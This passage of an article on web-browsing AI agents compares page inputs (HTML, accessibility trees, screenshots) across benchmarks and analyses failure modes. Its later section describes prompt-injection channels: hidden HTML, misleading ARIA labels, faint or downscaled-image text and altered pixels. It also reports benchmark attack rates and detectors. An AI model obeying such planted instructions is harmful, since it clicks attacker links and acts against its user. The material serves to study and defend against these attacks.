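The kind of history matters, though. In 2024, *WorkArena* gave GPT-4o its own earlier reasoning instead of earlier pages, and its score fell from 45.5% to 42.4%. The drop is small, but *WorkArena* also reports that agents stuck to early decisions even when those decisions were wrong. With a record of page changes, the model can see what happened without rereading its own mistaken reasoning.

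Some agents use the list of changes for more than memory. *WebChallenger* (2026) computes which elements have been added, removed or modified at each step. When the agent opens a drop-down menu, it reads the options from the added elements instead of searching the page for them. The method fails on long lists of similar items, so WebChallenger writes a new summary from a screenshot instead.

With GPT-5.1, the changes-only record adds 6,950 tokens per step, or about 2.3 million for each extra task completed, which is not far below the figure for HTML. It suits caching better than HTML does, because past entries stay the same while a page keeps changing. Enomoto and colleagues haven't tested any kind of history with HTML. Ten full HTML pages would exceed 500,000 tokens, so a record of changes may be the only practical way to include a history alongside HTML.

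### Other websites and newer models

ServiceNow is an unusual site for testing HTML because its pages nest frames inside frames, use the company's own tags and are much longer than most. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs that imitate different periods of the web. They tested only open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Based on the ServiceNow results, one would expect models this small to have serious trouble with HTML.

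Little of that trouble appeared. Qwen-3 4B completed 20.5% of tasks with HTML and 20.4% with the tree. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a vision model from the same family, completed 24.3% with HTML and 23.0% with the tree. Gemma-3 12B had the largest gap, completing 15.3% with HTML and 18.3% with the tree. Weak models may be able to handle HTML if the pages are simple enough. If so, the advice to give them trees applies mainly to long pages.

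The results also don't divide neatly between open and proprietary models. Qwen3.5-122B is open, but it did better with the full HTML than with a fifth of it. The second paper adds conversations about real websites from the WebLinx dataset, where the score with cut HTML was 89% of the original. Visible text mattered most there. It was among the needed pieces in 25 of 42 cases, compared with 18 of 59 on WorkArena. The same team ran both studies, so the second isn't an independent check of the first. It also has no plain accessibility tree to compare with.

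Tests of newer proprietary models mostly leave out HTML. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the tree, alone or with a screenshot. *ComponentBench* (2026) includes GPT-5.4 with access to the DOM, but that version of the agent also has extra tools. These models might make better use of long pages than GPT-5.1 did, or they might be able to operate ServiceNow's list controls from the tree and no longer need the code.

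GPT-5.1 did slightly better on WebArena with less text, when Kwon and Lee grouped the tree into regions and left out the irrelevant ones. They compared this with an ordinary tree, so the result doesn't contradict the gain from HTML on WorkArena. But it suggests that a harness could get some of that gain from a better tree, one that keeps related elements together, marks covered buttons and includes developers' names for unlabelled controls.

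## Which inputs make clicking, typing and dragging more reliable?

An accessibility tree that names every field on the library's form helps an agent find the right one, but the agent still has to operate it, for example by dragging a slider to 1965 or picking a date before the calendar closes. Scores on whole tasks are a poor measure of this skill because an agent can also fail by forgetting an instruction or planning badly. Tests such as ScreenSpot check only whether a single click lands on its target.

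*ComponentBench*, by researchers at Duke University and Amazon, has 2,910 short tasks. There are 30 for each of 97 kinds of page component, from ordinary buttons to code editors.

### How the benchmark works

GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task descriptions, and Claude Code turned them into working pages. Nearly all the pages were built with three popular libraries of ready-made components (Ant Design, MUI and Mantine). One page has three similar tables, headed Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter the invoices to show late payments in euros, then press that table's "Apply" button. A program checks that the agent has filtered the right table, left the other two alone and applied the change. The correct answer is stored in a part of the page's code that the agent can't read.

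A person completed every task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter recording for comparison. On average it took 2.7 actions and 4.8 seconds. The agents had 20 steps per task and ran in four modes:

| Mode | What the model receives | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | A screenshot and the accessibility tree | By element ID, one action per step |
| Set-of-Marks | A screenshot with numbered boxes | By element ID, one action per step |
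| Coordinates | A screenshot | By coordinates, one action per step |
| Browser Use | A screenshot and a text version of the DOM | With the framework's own tools, up to four actions per step |

The tree, Set-of-Marks and coordinate modes share a harness based on BrowserGym. Browser Use is a separate framework with its own prompts and commands.

### Results by model

| Tasks completed | Tree | Set-of-Marks | Coordinates | Browser Use |
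|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% | 78.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Not tested | Not tested | 12.6% | Not tested |

In one harness, GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of the tasks with the accessibility tree and 48.9% with coordinates, a difference of about a thousand tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 83.8% with coordinates, 81.5% with the tree and 77.0% with Set-of-Marks. When the researchers ran several configurations twice on a sample of 278 tasks, overall scores differed by up to 1.4 points between runs. The 2.3-point lead of coordinates over the tree for GPT-5.4 could therefore be partly chance, but the 6.8-point gap between coordinates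 and Set-of-Marks is too large to be chance.

The two small OpenAI models differ mainly in how well they use screenshots. The newer one, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 28.2 points higher than GPT-5 mini with coordinates but 4.0 points lower with the tree. If other new models have improved in the same way, preventing missed clicks is a weaker reason to use element IDs than it used to be. Specialised training doesn't guarantee accurate clicks, though. UI-TARS, a small open model trained to operate screens, ran out of steps on 87% of the tasks.

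All six models that ran in both modes scored higher with the accessibility tree than with Set-of-Marks, by 2.5 to 22.6 points. Both modes supply a screenshot and use element IDs, so this is the benchmark's clearest evidence that page text helps. But part of the gap may come from the numbered boxes in Set-of-Marks, which can cover things the model needs to see.

### Dragging, sliders and text editors

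The researchers sorted the 97 components into 14 families. These are the five hardest and the three easiest, with scores averaged over the six models that ran in all four modes:

| Family | Tasks | Browser Use | Tree | Set-of-Marks | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag and drop | 120 | 29.7% | 72.1% | 31.8% | 57.4% |
| Sliders and other precise controls | 240 | 74.0% | 53.8% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
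| Advanced editors | 120 | 83.6% | 67.8% | 49.7% | 46.4% |
| Dates and times | 240 | 83.4% | 76.2% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Expanding and scrolling sections | 150 | 80.1% | 76.0% | 64.1% | 68.3% |
| Checkboxes, switches and similar choices | 270 | 97.2% | 85.7% | 83.3% | 79.0% |
| Dialogs and pop-ups | 270 | 96.4% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 80.7% |
| Buttons, links and navigation | 300 | 97.3% | 96.1% | 89.9% | 83.1% |

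Browser Use has the highest overall score but the lowest for drag and drop. *ComponentBench* attributes the low score to Browser Use's commands, which act on DOM elements and can't reproduce a real drag. To drag a card across a project board, a person presses the mouse button on the card, moves the pointer and releases the button over another column, while the board's script follows the pointer. Even GPT-5.4, which did better than average, completed 55% of the drag-and-drop tasks in Browser Use, compared with 63% with coordinates and 70% with the tree.

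The 31.8% for Set-of-Marks is more puzzling, because the tree mode also uses element IDs and scored more than twice as high. The researchers don't explain the gap. One likely reason is that BrowserGym's ID command for dragging needs IDs for both the item and the place to drop it, and Set-of-Marks may not number the second. It numbers elements that seem interactive, so a card may have a number while the empty column beside it has none. The tree can also list non-interactive elements, such as headings and list items, which gives the model more possible destinations. With coordinates, the model can choose any point on the screen.

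Two other findings fit this explanation. In SCUBA, an agent that could act only on numbered elements could not complete a task because an arrow had no number. In *ComponentBench*, success at moving the divider between two panels depended on whether the agent's view of the page listed the divider as a control. But the boxes might also have hidden the text on the cards, or the model might have needed the tree to work out their order. Numbering every possible destination and rerunning the tasks would help settle the question.

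IDs are also less useful when the agent has to drag something a certain distance. To widen a table column by 40 pixels, it must release the mouse at a point where there may be no element with an ID. Across the six models and four modes, agents completed an average of only 24.4% of the column-resizing tasks, the lowest score for any component. People needed an average of 1.7 actions to complete these tasks.

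Sliders also require an exact distance. Suppose the library's year slider runs from 1900 to 2020, is 240 pixels wide and starts 400 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot. The handle's position for a given year is

x = left edge + width × (year − first year) ÷ (last year − first year)

If a slider runs from 1900 at pixel 400 to 2020 at pixel 640, the position for 1965 is 400 + 240 × 65/120 = 530. Each pixel represents half a year, so a drag that ends 5 pixels off is wrong by two or three years. The arithmetic is easy, but the model first has to judge where the slider starts and ends in the screenshot.

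The arrow keys avoid this problem, as Anthropic's advice on small targets suggests. But at one year per press, going from 1900 to 1965 takes 65 presses, and an agent limited to one action per step gets only 20 actions in 20 steps. Browser Use can perform up to 80 in the same number of steps, which may account for some of its lead on precise controls, although the researchers didn't test it with a lower action limit.

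Browser Use leads by almost 16 points on advanced editors, which include formatted-text and code editors. To make a word bold, an agent has to select it and keep it selected while pressing a toolbar button. Agents in the benchmark usually found the toolbar but couldn't make or hold the selection. Reading and acting on the DOM probably helps here, and sending the selection and the button press in the same turn might too.

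Agents failed in over 40% of attempts on nine components that took people no more than two actions. Most of these components involve dragging or precise positioning. An exception is the browser's ordinary drop-down menu, where agents failed in 53.1% of attempts, perhaps because screenshots can omit its options. The researchers found no component that was hard for people and easy for agents.

### How the agents failed

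The researchers used a program to classify 8,864 failed attempts that five models made in the tree, Set-of-Marks and coordinate modes. They also had GPT-5.4 read the action logs and screenshots from 2,752 failed attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and assign a main cause to each failure.

| Main cause | Sorted by program | Labelled by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Set a slider or meter to the wrong value | 20.2% | No such category |
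| Lost an open pop-up, editing mode or selection | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Didn't apply or confirm the change | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Used the wrong element, or the right kind in the wrong place | 11.2% | 31.6% |
| Repeated itself without progress | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Didn't know how to operate the component | 9.6% | 24.1% |
| Couldn't carry out a drag | 4.3% | No such category |
| Chose the wrong value | 3.6% | 3.3% |
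| Other or unclear | 8.4% | 0.3% |

In one slider-like task, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a server's load meter to 42%. The meter was about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel equaled about one percentage point. The model picked the right meter immediately and moved it from 15% to 28%, but ran out of steps before reaching the target. It had interpreted the instruction correctly, and better page text might not have helped it drag the meter the right distance.

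Other controls disappear before the agent has finished with them. For example, a right-click menu may close when the agent clicks elsewhere, and selected text may lose its highlighting. An agent that can't send actions in batches has to wait for a new observation before its next action, which a person would do within a second.

An agent can also choose the right settings but never apply them. On the invoices page, it might set both filters correctly and then stop, or press "Apply" in the Payouts table instead. Similarly, in grids of editable data, agents found the correct row but didn't know how to open the cell for editing or save the new value.

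When an agent drags the wrong item, it can look as if the drag itself failed. GPT-5 mini had to move "Editor" from a list of available roles to a list of assigned ones. It aimed one row too high and moved "Admin" instead. It later moved "Editor" as well but never put "Admin" back, so the final list was wrong even though both drags had worked.

In 55.8% of the failed attempts, the agent ended up repeating itself, usually because of an earlier mistake. On one project board, for instance, GPT-5.4 mini misread the order it was supposed to copy and concluded that the cards already matched. It then spent all 20 steps declaring the task complete without dragging anything, so more steps wouldn't have helped.

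The shares in the table are approximate. The sorting program assumes a cause based on the component, so it classifies a failed slider task as a wrong setting unless the log shows a different cause. The results therefore partly reflect which components the researchers chose. They also had Claude Opus 4.8 challenge their explanations of 20 failures, and it changed five labels.

### Why crowded pages favour text

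The tasks also vary in clutter, the amount of unrelated material around the target. With moderate clutter, the average score for coordinates fell by 14.3 points. It fell by only 0.2 with the tree and 0.8 with Browser Use. For GPT-5.4, this was enough to change which mode worked best in the shared harness:

| GPT-5.4 | No clutter | Moderate clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 86.1% | 72.6% |
| Tree | 81.6% | 82.3% |

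Clutter on a page gives an agent that works from screenshots more wrong places to click, and such agents did click the wrong place more often on cluttered pages. A model that has the accessibility tree can still find a button by its name.

Closely spaced controls had a similar effect, lowering scores by 13.6 points with coordinates and by 4.5 with the accessibility tree. The tree did worse with close spacing than with clutter, and *ComponentBench* doesn't explain why.

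The cluttered and uncluttered pages contain different tasks, and the researchers used clutter to make some tasks harder, so GPT-5.4's drop with coordinates could have causes other than the clutter. But its score with the tree rose slightly on the same cluttered tasks, so they can't simply have been harder in general. GPT-5.4 completed about 33 more of the 339 moderately cluttered tasks with the tree than with coordinates.

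GPT-5.4's slightly better overall score with coordinates therefore depends on the mix of pages. Sixty per cent of the benchmark's tasks have no clutter, and with more crowded pages, the model could have scored higher using the accessibility tree. A developer choosing inputs for a busy shopping site would learn more from the scores on cluttered pages than from the average.

### What the four modes can't separate

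The tree mode includes a screenshot, so GPT-5 mini's 83.1% is for the tree and screenshot together. *ComponentBench* therefore doesn't show how well an agent can operate these components from text alone.

The comparison between the tree and coordinates also changes two things at once. GPT-5 mini lost both the page text and the element IDs, and either loss could account for most of its 34-point drop. The researchers could separate the two by giving a model the tree, including each element's position, and having it click by coordinates. *UI-CUBE* (2025), another benchmark, would suit this test because its agents can look at screenshots or inspect the DOM but must always click, drag and scroll by pixel coordinates.

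Browser Use scored 90.4% with GPT-5.4, so the whole package works well. But it differs from the other modes in its prompts, commands and number of actions, as well as in its view of the page, so the score isn't evidence that DOM text is better than an accessibility tree.

The benchmark may also underrate coordinates. BrowserGym's screenshots don't show the mouse pointer, and the GPT models ran through OpenAI's general interface instead of its computer tool. The benchmark also doesn't include the newest models. On 912 harder tasks that the team built later, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 65.4% with coordinates and Gemini 3 Flash completed 60.9%. Gemini completed 84.5% with Browser Use, so structured access still gave it a large advantage on difficult components.

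### From single controls to whole tasks

Small differences in reliability matter more when a task involves several controls. If an agent operates each control correctly with probability p, and failures are independent, its chance of getting n controls right is pⁿ. For five controls at 80% reliability:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The agent would complete only about a third of such tasks. To complete 80%, it would have to operate each control correctly about 95.6% of the time. On buttons and links, models averaged 96.1% with the tree and 83.1% with coordinates. Over five such controls, the gap would widen to 82% with the tree and 40% with coordinates.

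Real failures are unlikely to be independent. Suppose an agent can operate every control on 80% of websites and none on the rest. It would succeed on 80% of individual controls and also on 80% of five-control tasks. Clustered failures like these make the success rate on longer tasks higher than the formula predicts. An agent might also notice and correct a mistake later in a long task, though *ComponentBench*'s scores already allow for some retries. The 33% figure illustrates how errors can accumulate, but the researchers haven't yet checked how well component scores predict success on longer tasks.

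An agent that succeeds may still be slow. The benchmark compares each successful attempt with the human recording of the same task:

| GPT-5.4 | Tree | Set-of-Marks | Coordinates | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Completed in no more steps than a person | 56.5% | 49.6% | 48.1% | 40.6% |
| Agent's average time | 31.9 s | 35.0 s | 23.0 s | 36.2 s |
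| Person's average time on those tasks | 4.0 s | 3.7 s | 4.2 s | 4.6 s |

Agents using the accessibility tree took the fewest steps. A command that identifies an element by its ID can sometimes replace several human actions, such as opening a menu and then clicking an option. Browser Use took the most steps, even though one of its steps can contain four actions.

GPT-5.4 was fastest with coordinates, by about nine seconds. But average times in the benchmark varied by as much as 11 seconds between repeated runs, so this advantage may not be real. Agents were clearly slower than people, taking between 3.6 and 21.5 times as long across all the models. GPT-5 mini with coordinates was the slowest.

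The human figures come mainly from one person. Two others repeated the sample of 278 tasks and needed almost the same number of actions. The agents tested on this sample used 1.27 to 3.02 times as many actions as people on the tasks the agents solved.

### Changes in theme, interruptions and markup

An agent that can use one version of a page may fail when the site's owner redesigns it. To measure this, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025), in *OpenApps*, built six simple applications, including a calendar, a map and a shop, whose appearance and content researchers can change separately. They ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list. These are some of the results:

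| Average success | Default | Dark theme | Black and white | Script-style font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, screenshots only | 41% | 5% | 42% | 43% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, tree and screenshot | 75% | 69% | 77% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, tree and screenshot | 78% | 81% | 82% | 84% |

UI-TARS performed far worse with the dark theme, but the theme had little effect on the agents that also received the accessibility tree, which doesn't include colours. However, UI-TARS is also a much smaller model than the other two, so the tree may not explain all of the difference.

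In Ullrich and colleagues' test of screen sizes, UI-TARS completed 6% of tasks in the dark theme at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels but 61% at 1,280 by 720. With the default theme, it did slightly better on the larger screen (69% against 63%). The team suggests that low contrast in the dark theme may explain the poor result, but this is doubtful as a full explanation because contrast should be about the same at both sizes. Something about the combination of dark colours and a large screen must have caused the failure.

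They also tested GPT-4o with and without the tree on a small set of tasks. It completed all of them with the tree and 11% with only a screenshot. Its score without the tree was also 11% in the dark theme, so a stable score doesn't always mean an agent copes well with change, because it may do equally badly in both themes. GPT-4o is an old model, and the scores for newer ones in *ComponentBench* suggest many would do far better with only a screenshot.

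The tasks in *OpenApps* are basic, and its applications are simpler than commercial ones. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a review of testing methods, credits it with checking the application's complete state and varying appearance and content independently. But the review notes that the tasks come from templates that nobody checked in a separate step.

Everyday disruptions still seem to be a problem for agents running on newer models. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added pop-ups, delays, inconsistent labels and other disturbances to saved websites and phone apps, then tested five web agents and two phone agents. Claude's computer-use agent ran on Opus 4.8 and the others on GPT-5.5. Each agent tried every task three times, and a task counted as completed if at least one attempt worked. The disturbances lowered the agents' success rates by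 13.8% to 78.6% relative to their original scores, so an agent that had completed 80% of the undisturbed tasks would fall to between 69% and 17%.

The web agents range from one that controls the desktop through screenshots to others that use structured browser commands. They also differ in their prompts and in how they decide what to do next, so their inputs alone can't explain the differences in their results. But the results vary widely even though most of the agents used the same model, so the harness evidently matters a great deal.

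A designer can also change how well an agent works without changing what people see. *Affora* (Gao, 2026) built the same 60 components in plain HTML and with eight component libraries, then gave a mid-tier model the same tasks in each version. The model completed 91% of them with plain HTML and between 68.3% and 86.7% with the libraries. The three libraries used for almost all of *ComponentBench*'s pages scored 82% (Ant Design), 77% (Mantine) and 68% (MUI). Agents that rely on page structure might therefore do better on simpler sites than they did in *ComponentBench*. Sliders were difficult in every version, and the model succeeded in only three of 27 attempts.

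In another experiment, Gao tested five components in 16 visual themes without changing their structure. The agent completed 99.5% of tasks through the DOM and 92% with marked screenshots. This is much better than UI-TARS did in the dark theme, but Gao's marked screenshots came with a list of possible targets. An agent that has to find controls in a plain image might be less consistent.

Much of the difference between the component versions came from missing information. Some versions left out a control's role or state, or didn't list the available choices until the agent opened a menu. Gao repaired a set of components in two stages. Correcting the roles, names and states raised success from 43% to 67%, and adding the available choices and current state to the page's structure raised it to 90%. Gao designed both the test and the design system it supports, so an independent trial would be useful.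 The repairs are still evidence that the page's markup causes some failures that are blamed on models.

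## Mislabelled, hidden and planted content: what each input lets through

Gao's repairs helped because they made the page's structure match what its controls did. On other pages the two don't match, and an agent acts on whichever version the harness sends. Suppose the library's developer copies a "Cancel" button, changes the visible text to "Apply" and forgets to change the ARIA label. An agent that reads the accessibility tree finds a button called "Cancel", while one that works from screenshots finds a button marked "Apply", and neither can tell from its input that the other label exists.

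Some people create such disagreements on purpose. Anyone who can post a review, send an email or buy an advertisement can put text and images in front of an agent, and a page's owner can put anything on the page. The model receives the user's request and the page's content in the same prompt, so it may treat text written by a stranger as an instruction.

### Labels that are present but wrong

*How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes a test in which Merj, a web consultancy, gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked an agent to save a document. The agent clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 runs.

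If the agent had at least a 12% chance of picking the right button first, it would fail 25 times in a row less than 5% of the time. So this agent was almost certain to go wrong on this page. The result is weak evidence about other agents, because Merj ran several models through about 100 purpose-built tests and this figure is for one agent on one test. Merj has also built a system for monitoring agents on clients' websites, so it has a commercial reason to publicise such failures. Zecchini warns that a scenario that failed in December may pass with a newer model.

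An ARIA label doesn't appear on the screen, so a plain screenshot couldn't have misled the agent in this way. The agent may have read the label in the DOM text or the accessibility tree, or it may have read the screen correctly and then used a command that finds buttons by accessible name, as Playwright's role search does.

OpenAI's Atlas browser relies on these labels, using ARIA tags to interpret a page's structure and controls, according to OpenAI guidance quoted in Search Engine Journal's *How AI Agents See Your Website (And How To Build For Them)*. Vardanyan thought Atlas worked from screenshots, so it may use both.

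Wrong labels also turn up on ordinary websites. Roselli (2019), in *Uncanny A11y*, lists mistakes that developers make repeatedly when they try to improve accessibility, and one of them is using `aria-label` for a hint instead of a name. If the library's developer added the hint "Opens in a new window" to the "Apply" button, the hint would replace "Apply" in the tree:

```
- button "Opens in a new window" [ref=e12]
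```

An agent looking for a way to apply could easily pass over it. So could a blind applicant using a screen reader.

Roselli notes that automated accessibility checkers don't report these mistakes because the code is technically valid. WebAIM's automated counts therefore probably leave out most labels that are present but wrong. Lighthouse, Chrome's tool for testing web pages, now has a set of audits for agents. One of them checks that every interactive element has a name, which both of Merj's buttons had.

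The site's owner may never hear about the problem. As Zecchini points out, a person who can't use a button may write to complain, but an agent usually tells its user that it couldn't finish, or tries again. If an agent submits the same form eleven times, the site's statistics can make it look like a single customer who kept trying.

A harness could catch many of these mistakes with a simple check, because the DOM contains both the visible text and the label. If the two have no words in common, the harness can print both, for example `button "Cancel" (shown as "Save")`. The model still has to choose between them, but its input now shows the mismatch.

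### Covered buttons and late changes

A page can mislead an agent even when every label is right, because the accessibility tree can list controls that are covered by something else. It still lists the "Apply" button under the cookie banner, and Takeshita and colleagues' agent tried to use a flight search behind a privacy dialog for the same reason.

An observation can also be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring* explains that advertisements, images without set dimensions and late content can move elements after an agent has located them. Lighthouse therefore includes Cumulative Layout Shift, a measure of how much a page's visible content jumps around, in its audits for agents. Each shift gets a score:

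shift score = share of the window affected × distance moved ÷ the window's longer side

Suppose an advertisement 72 pixels high loads at the top of the library's page, in a window of 1280 by 720 pixels, and pushes everything down. The whole window is affected, so the score is at most 1 × 72/1280, or about 0.056. Google counts anything up to 0.1 as good. But the "Apply" button is only 40 pixels high, so a click aimed at its old position misses it. The cookie banner covers the button but adds nothing to the score, because it slides over the page without moving anything else.

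A good layout score is some reassurance for human readers but much less for an agent that clicks by coordinate. The measure was designed for people, who look at a button as they press it. An agent spends several seconds choosing where to click after it looks at the page, and the layout can shift in that time.

The longer that gap, the more likely the page is to change during it. FillApp's agent took three to five seconds per action. If part of a page changes every 30 seconds and the agent takes four seconds to respond, a change will fall between observation and action on about one step in eight (4/30, or 13%). Most such changes are harmless because they don't affect the element the agent has chosen. Batching actions increases the risk, because the agent's view of the page is older by the time it takes the last action.

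Measurements from realistic pages are less specific. Wu and colleagues' results combine pop-ups, delays and other disturbances, so they show that these disturbances harm agents' performance but not how often an outdated observation is the cause.

### Where planted instructions can be

An attacker can use several parts of a page, and each form of the page carries a different selection of them:

| Where the planted content is | DOM text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
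|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text, such as a review or pop-up | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is in the window |
| Text that exists only in the code | Yes | Some of it, including ARIA labels and transparent text | No |
| The destination of a link or button | Yes | Only if the harness adds it | No |
| Changes to an image | Only the image's address and text alternative | Only the text alternative | Yes |

Researchers have demonstrated attacks through all of these. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which attackers wrote ordinary-looking posts on sites such as Reddit, added hidden HTML elements, or altered a product photograph. One attack it describes, WebInject, changes a page's pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

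*It's a TRAP!* cites reports from outside the laboratory that instructions in Reddit posts misled Perplexity's Comet browser and that Gemini followed invisible text in Gmail messages. Instructions in posts reach an agent whatever form of the page it receives. Invisible text should reach an agent that reads text but usually not one that reads screenshots.

Screenshots aren't a complete defence against hidden text, though. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, cite work on text too faint for people to notice and on instructions that become visible only after software shrinks an image. Harnesses often shrink screenshots to save tokens, so a user could see nothing odd on the full-size page while the model receives an image in which the instructions are visible. A harness that keeps a log for its user should therefore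 save the image it sent to the model.

Almost every agent has trouble telling where links lead. The browser agents that Zhang and colleagues studied received a screenshot and a list of controls, each with an index, a role and a label. Neither input shows a button's destination, so the agent can't tell that an ordinary-looking button opens an attacker's page until it clicks. The raw DOM has a clear advantage over simplified versions of it here, because it can include the destination.

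Direct tools are another way for planted text to reach an agent. The website supplies the names, descriptions and results of WebMCP tools, so this can happen even if the agent never looks at the page.

An agent with only one input can be misled through fewer channels. A screenshot agent can't follow text that exists only in the code, and an accessibility-tree agent can't respond to altered pixels. An agent that receives every input can be misled through any of them, although its harness can also check one input against another.

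### How often agents follow planted text

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tests the first of these channels, visible text in places that ordinary users can edit. The benchmark uses copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. Each site has three ordinary tasks, such as summarising a profile or looking for a discount code in reviews. The benchmark combines every task with 35 planted texts, each with a button or link to an outside page. An attack counts as successful if the agent clicks that button or link.

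All the agents read the accessibility tree:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

The attack rates come from 630 runs per model and have margins of error of three or four percentage points. Across all six models, 948 of 3,780 attacks worked, or about 25%.

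GPT-5 was the most capable model and the hardest to mislead. But a low attack success rate can also mean that an agent is bad at using websites. Even with no attack, Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, so in some runs it may have failed before it reached the planted text. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

Counting a single click makes the test objective, because the researchers don't need another model to decide whether an agent was misled. They argue that the click is the right thing to count because the attacker controls everything the agent reads from then on, although the agent might recognise the outside page as irrelevant and go back.

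In a controlled comparison on one email task, three models clicked planted buttons in 46% to 66% of runs and planted links in 6% to 9%. Across the benchmark, more than three quarters of the successful attacks used buttons. Many websites don't let reviewers add working buttons, so the 25% average may overstate the danger from an ordinary review, though that figure is more realistic for email and advertisements.

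Attacks also succeeded more often when the task required the agent to read the planted text. On the LinkedIn copy, attacks in the "About" section of a person's profile succeeded far more often than attacks in someone else's post. An agent asked to assess a candidate has to read what the candidate wrote, so the harness can't simply leave that text out.

The accessibility tree doesn't record who wrote each part of a page. A button in a stranger's review has the same role and format as one that belongs to the site. Often the only clue to its origin is the container around it, and BrowserGym's conversion removes plain containers that have no name. In a screenshot, the reviewer's name and the frame around the review may make the origin clearer, though models may not use these clues.

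The same model can respond differently to similar attacks. On the restaurant site, Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted one planted notice as a genuine requirement and clicked. On a related task, it warned the user that differently worded text was suspicious. Gemini followed an attack on the calendar site in one run and ignored it in another with the same set-up, so a single refusal in testing is weak evidence that an agent will resist an attack.

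### What TRAP's comparison of inputs can show

The researchers also tested whether adding a screenshot changed the attack rate. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the calendar site both ways:

| What the agent received | Runs | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 104 | 9 | 8.7% |
| Tree and screenshot | 105 | 11 | 10.5% |

The difference isn't statistically significant. The test gave a p-value above 0.5, which means a gap at least this large would appear more than half the time even if the screenshot had no effect.

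That is different from showing that the two inputs are equally safe. With only 20 successful attacks in total, chance could hide a large effect. The uncertainty in the difference between the two rates is

√(0.087 × 0.913 ÷ 104 + 0.105 × 0.895 ÷ 105) ≈ 0.041

or about 4.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far on each side of the measured difference of 1.8 points, from about −6 to +10. Adding the screenshot could therefore have cut successful attacks by two thirds or doubled them, and either would be compatible with these results.

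To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 8.7%, the researchers would have needed about 230 runs with each input. To detect a rise from 8.7% to 13%, they would have needed about 800. Both figures assume that the runs are independent, but the runs here seem to reuse the same 35 planted texts on each of three calendar tasks, so they carry less information than 105 unrelated attacks would.

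The comparison also covers only visible text, where we would expect the inputs to differ least. The planted text was part of the event's visible details, so it was in the tree and could also appear in the screenshot. The experiment doesn't show what happens with altered images or with text that exists only in the code. The researchers left image attacks out of the benchmark because they had no scalable way to produce them. They also didn't publish results for an agent that received only a screenshot, so we can't tell from this work whether removing the page text would help.

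They say they noticed very small differences when they tried HTML, but they give figures only for the two inputs in the table. The result supports their decision to run the main benchmark on trees, which cost less and work with more models, but it doesn't settle which input a developer should choose for safety.

### What detectors read

A harness can run a detector on each page before the agent acts. Like an agent, the detector can find only what its own input contains.

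SnapGuard, the detector that Du and colleagues built, reads only the screenshot. It combines two signals. The first measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the picture, since Du and colleagues found that planted content tends to make a page look unusually smooth. If g is the strength of the edge at each pixel, the measure is

φ = average of g² − (average of g)²

SnapGuard treats a low value as suspicious. For the second signal, it inverts the colours in nearly white areas to make faint text easier to recognise, then searches the recognised text for phrases that urge the reader to act.

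Across eight kinds of attack and two sets of harmless pages, SnapGuard had an F1 score of 0.75. A prompt that asked GPT-4o to do the same job scored 0.71. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 0.75 could mean that the detector catches three quarters of attacks and that three quarters of its alarms are real. It could also mean that the detector catches every attack but 40% of its alarms are false (precision 0.6, recall 1).

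SnapGuard's clearer advantage is speed. It took 1.81 seconds per page, while the GPT-4o prompt took 14.50. Checking every page in a 24-step task, about the average length for SCUBA's mixed-input agent, would add 43 seconds with SnapGuard and nearly six minutes with GPT-4o. SnapGuard also needs no extra graphics memory. The 0.04 difference in F1 is much less impressive, particularly as GPT-4o is now an old model.

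Other detectors read more of the page. According to Zhang and colleagues, WARD is a small vision-language model that takes the screenshot, the HTML and the user's task, and decides whether the page is malicious. It is the only one of these detectors that could notice when a button looks right for the task but leads to the wrong place. Its developers also trained it to withstand attackers who adapt their wording. However, a guard that read long pages in full would have to process as many tokens as an agent that reads HTML.

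WAInjectBench is a benchmark for comparing detectors. Its own baselines include one classifier for text and another for images, each of which first converts its input to a list of numbers. These are the main differences in what each approach can find:

| Detector | Reads | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|
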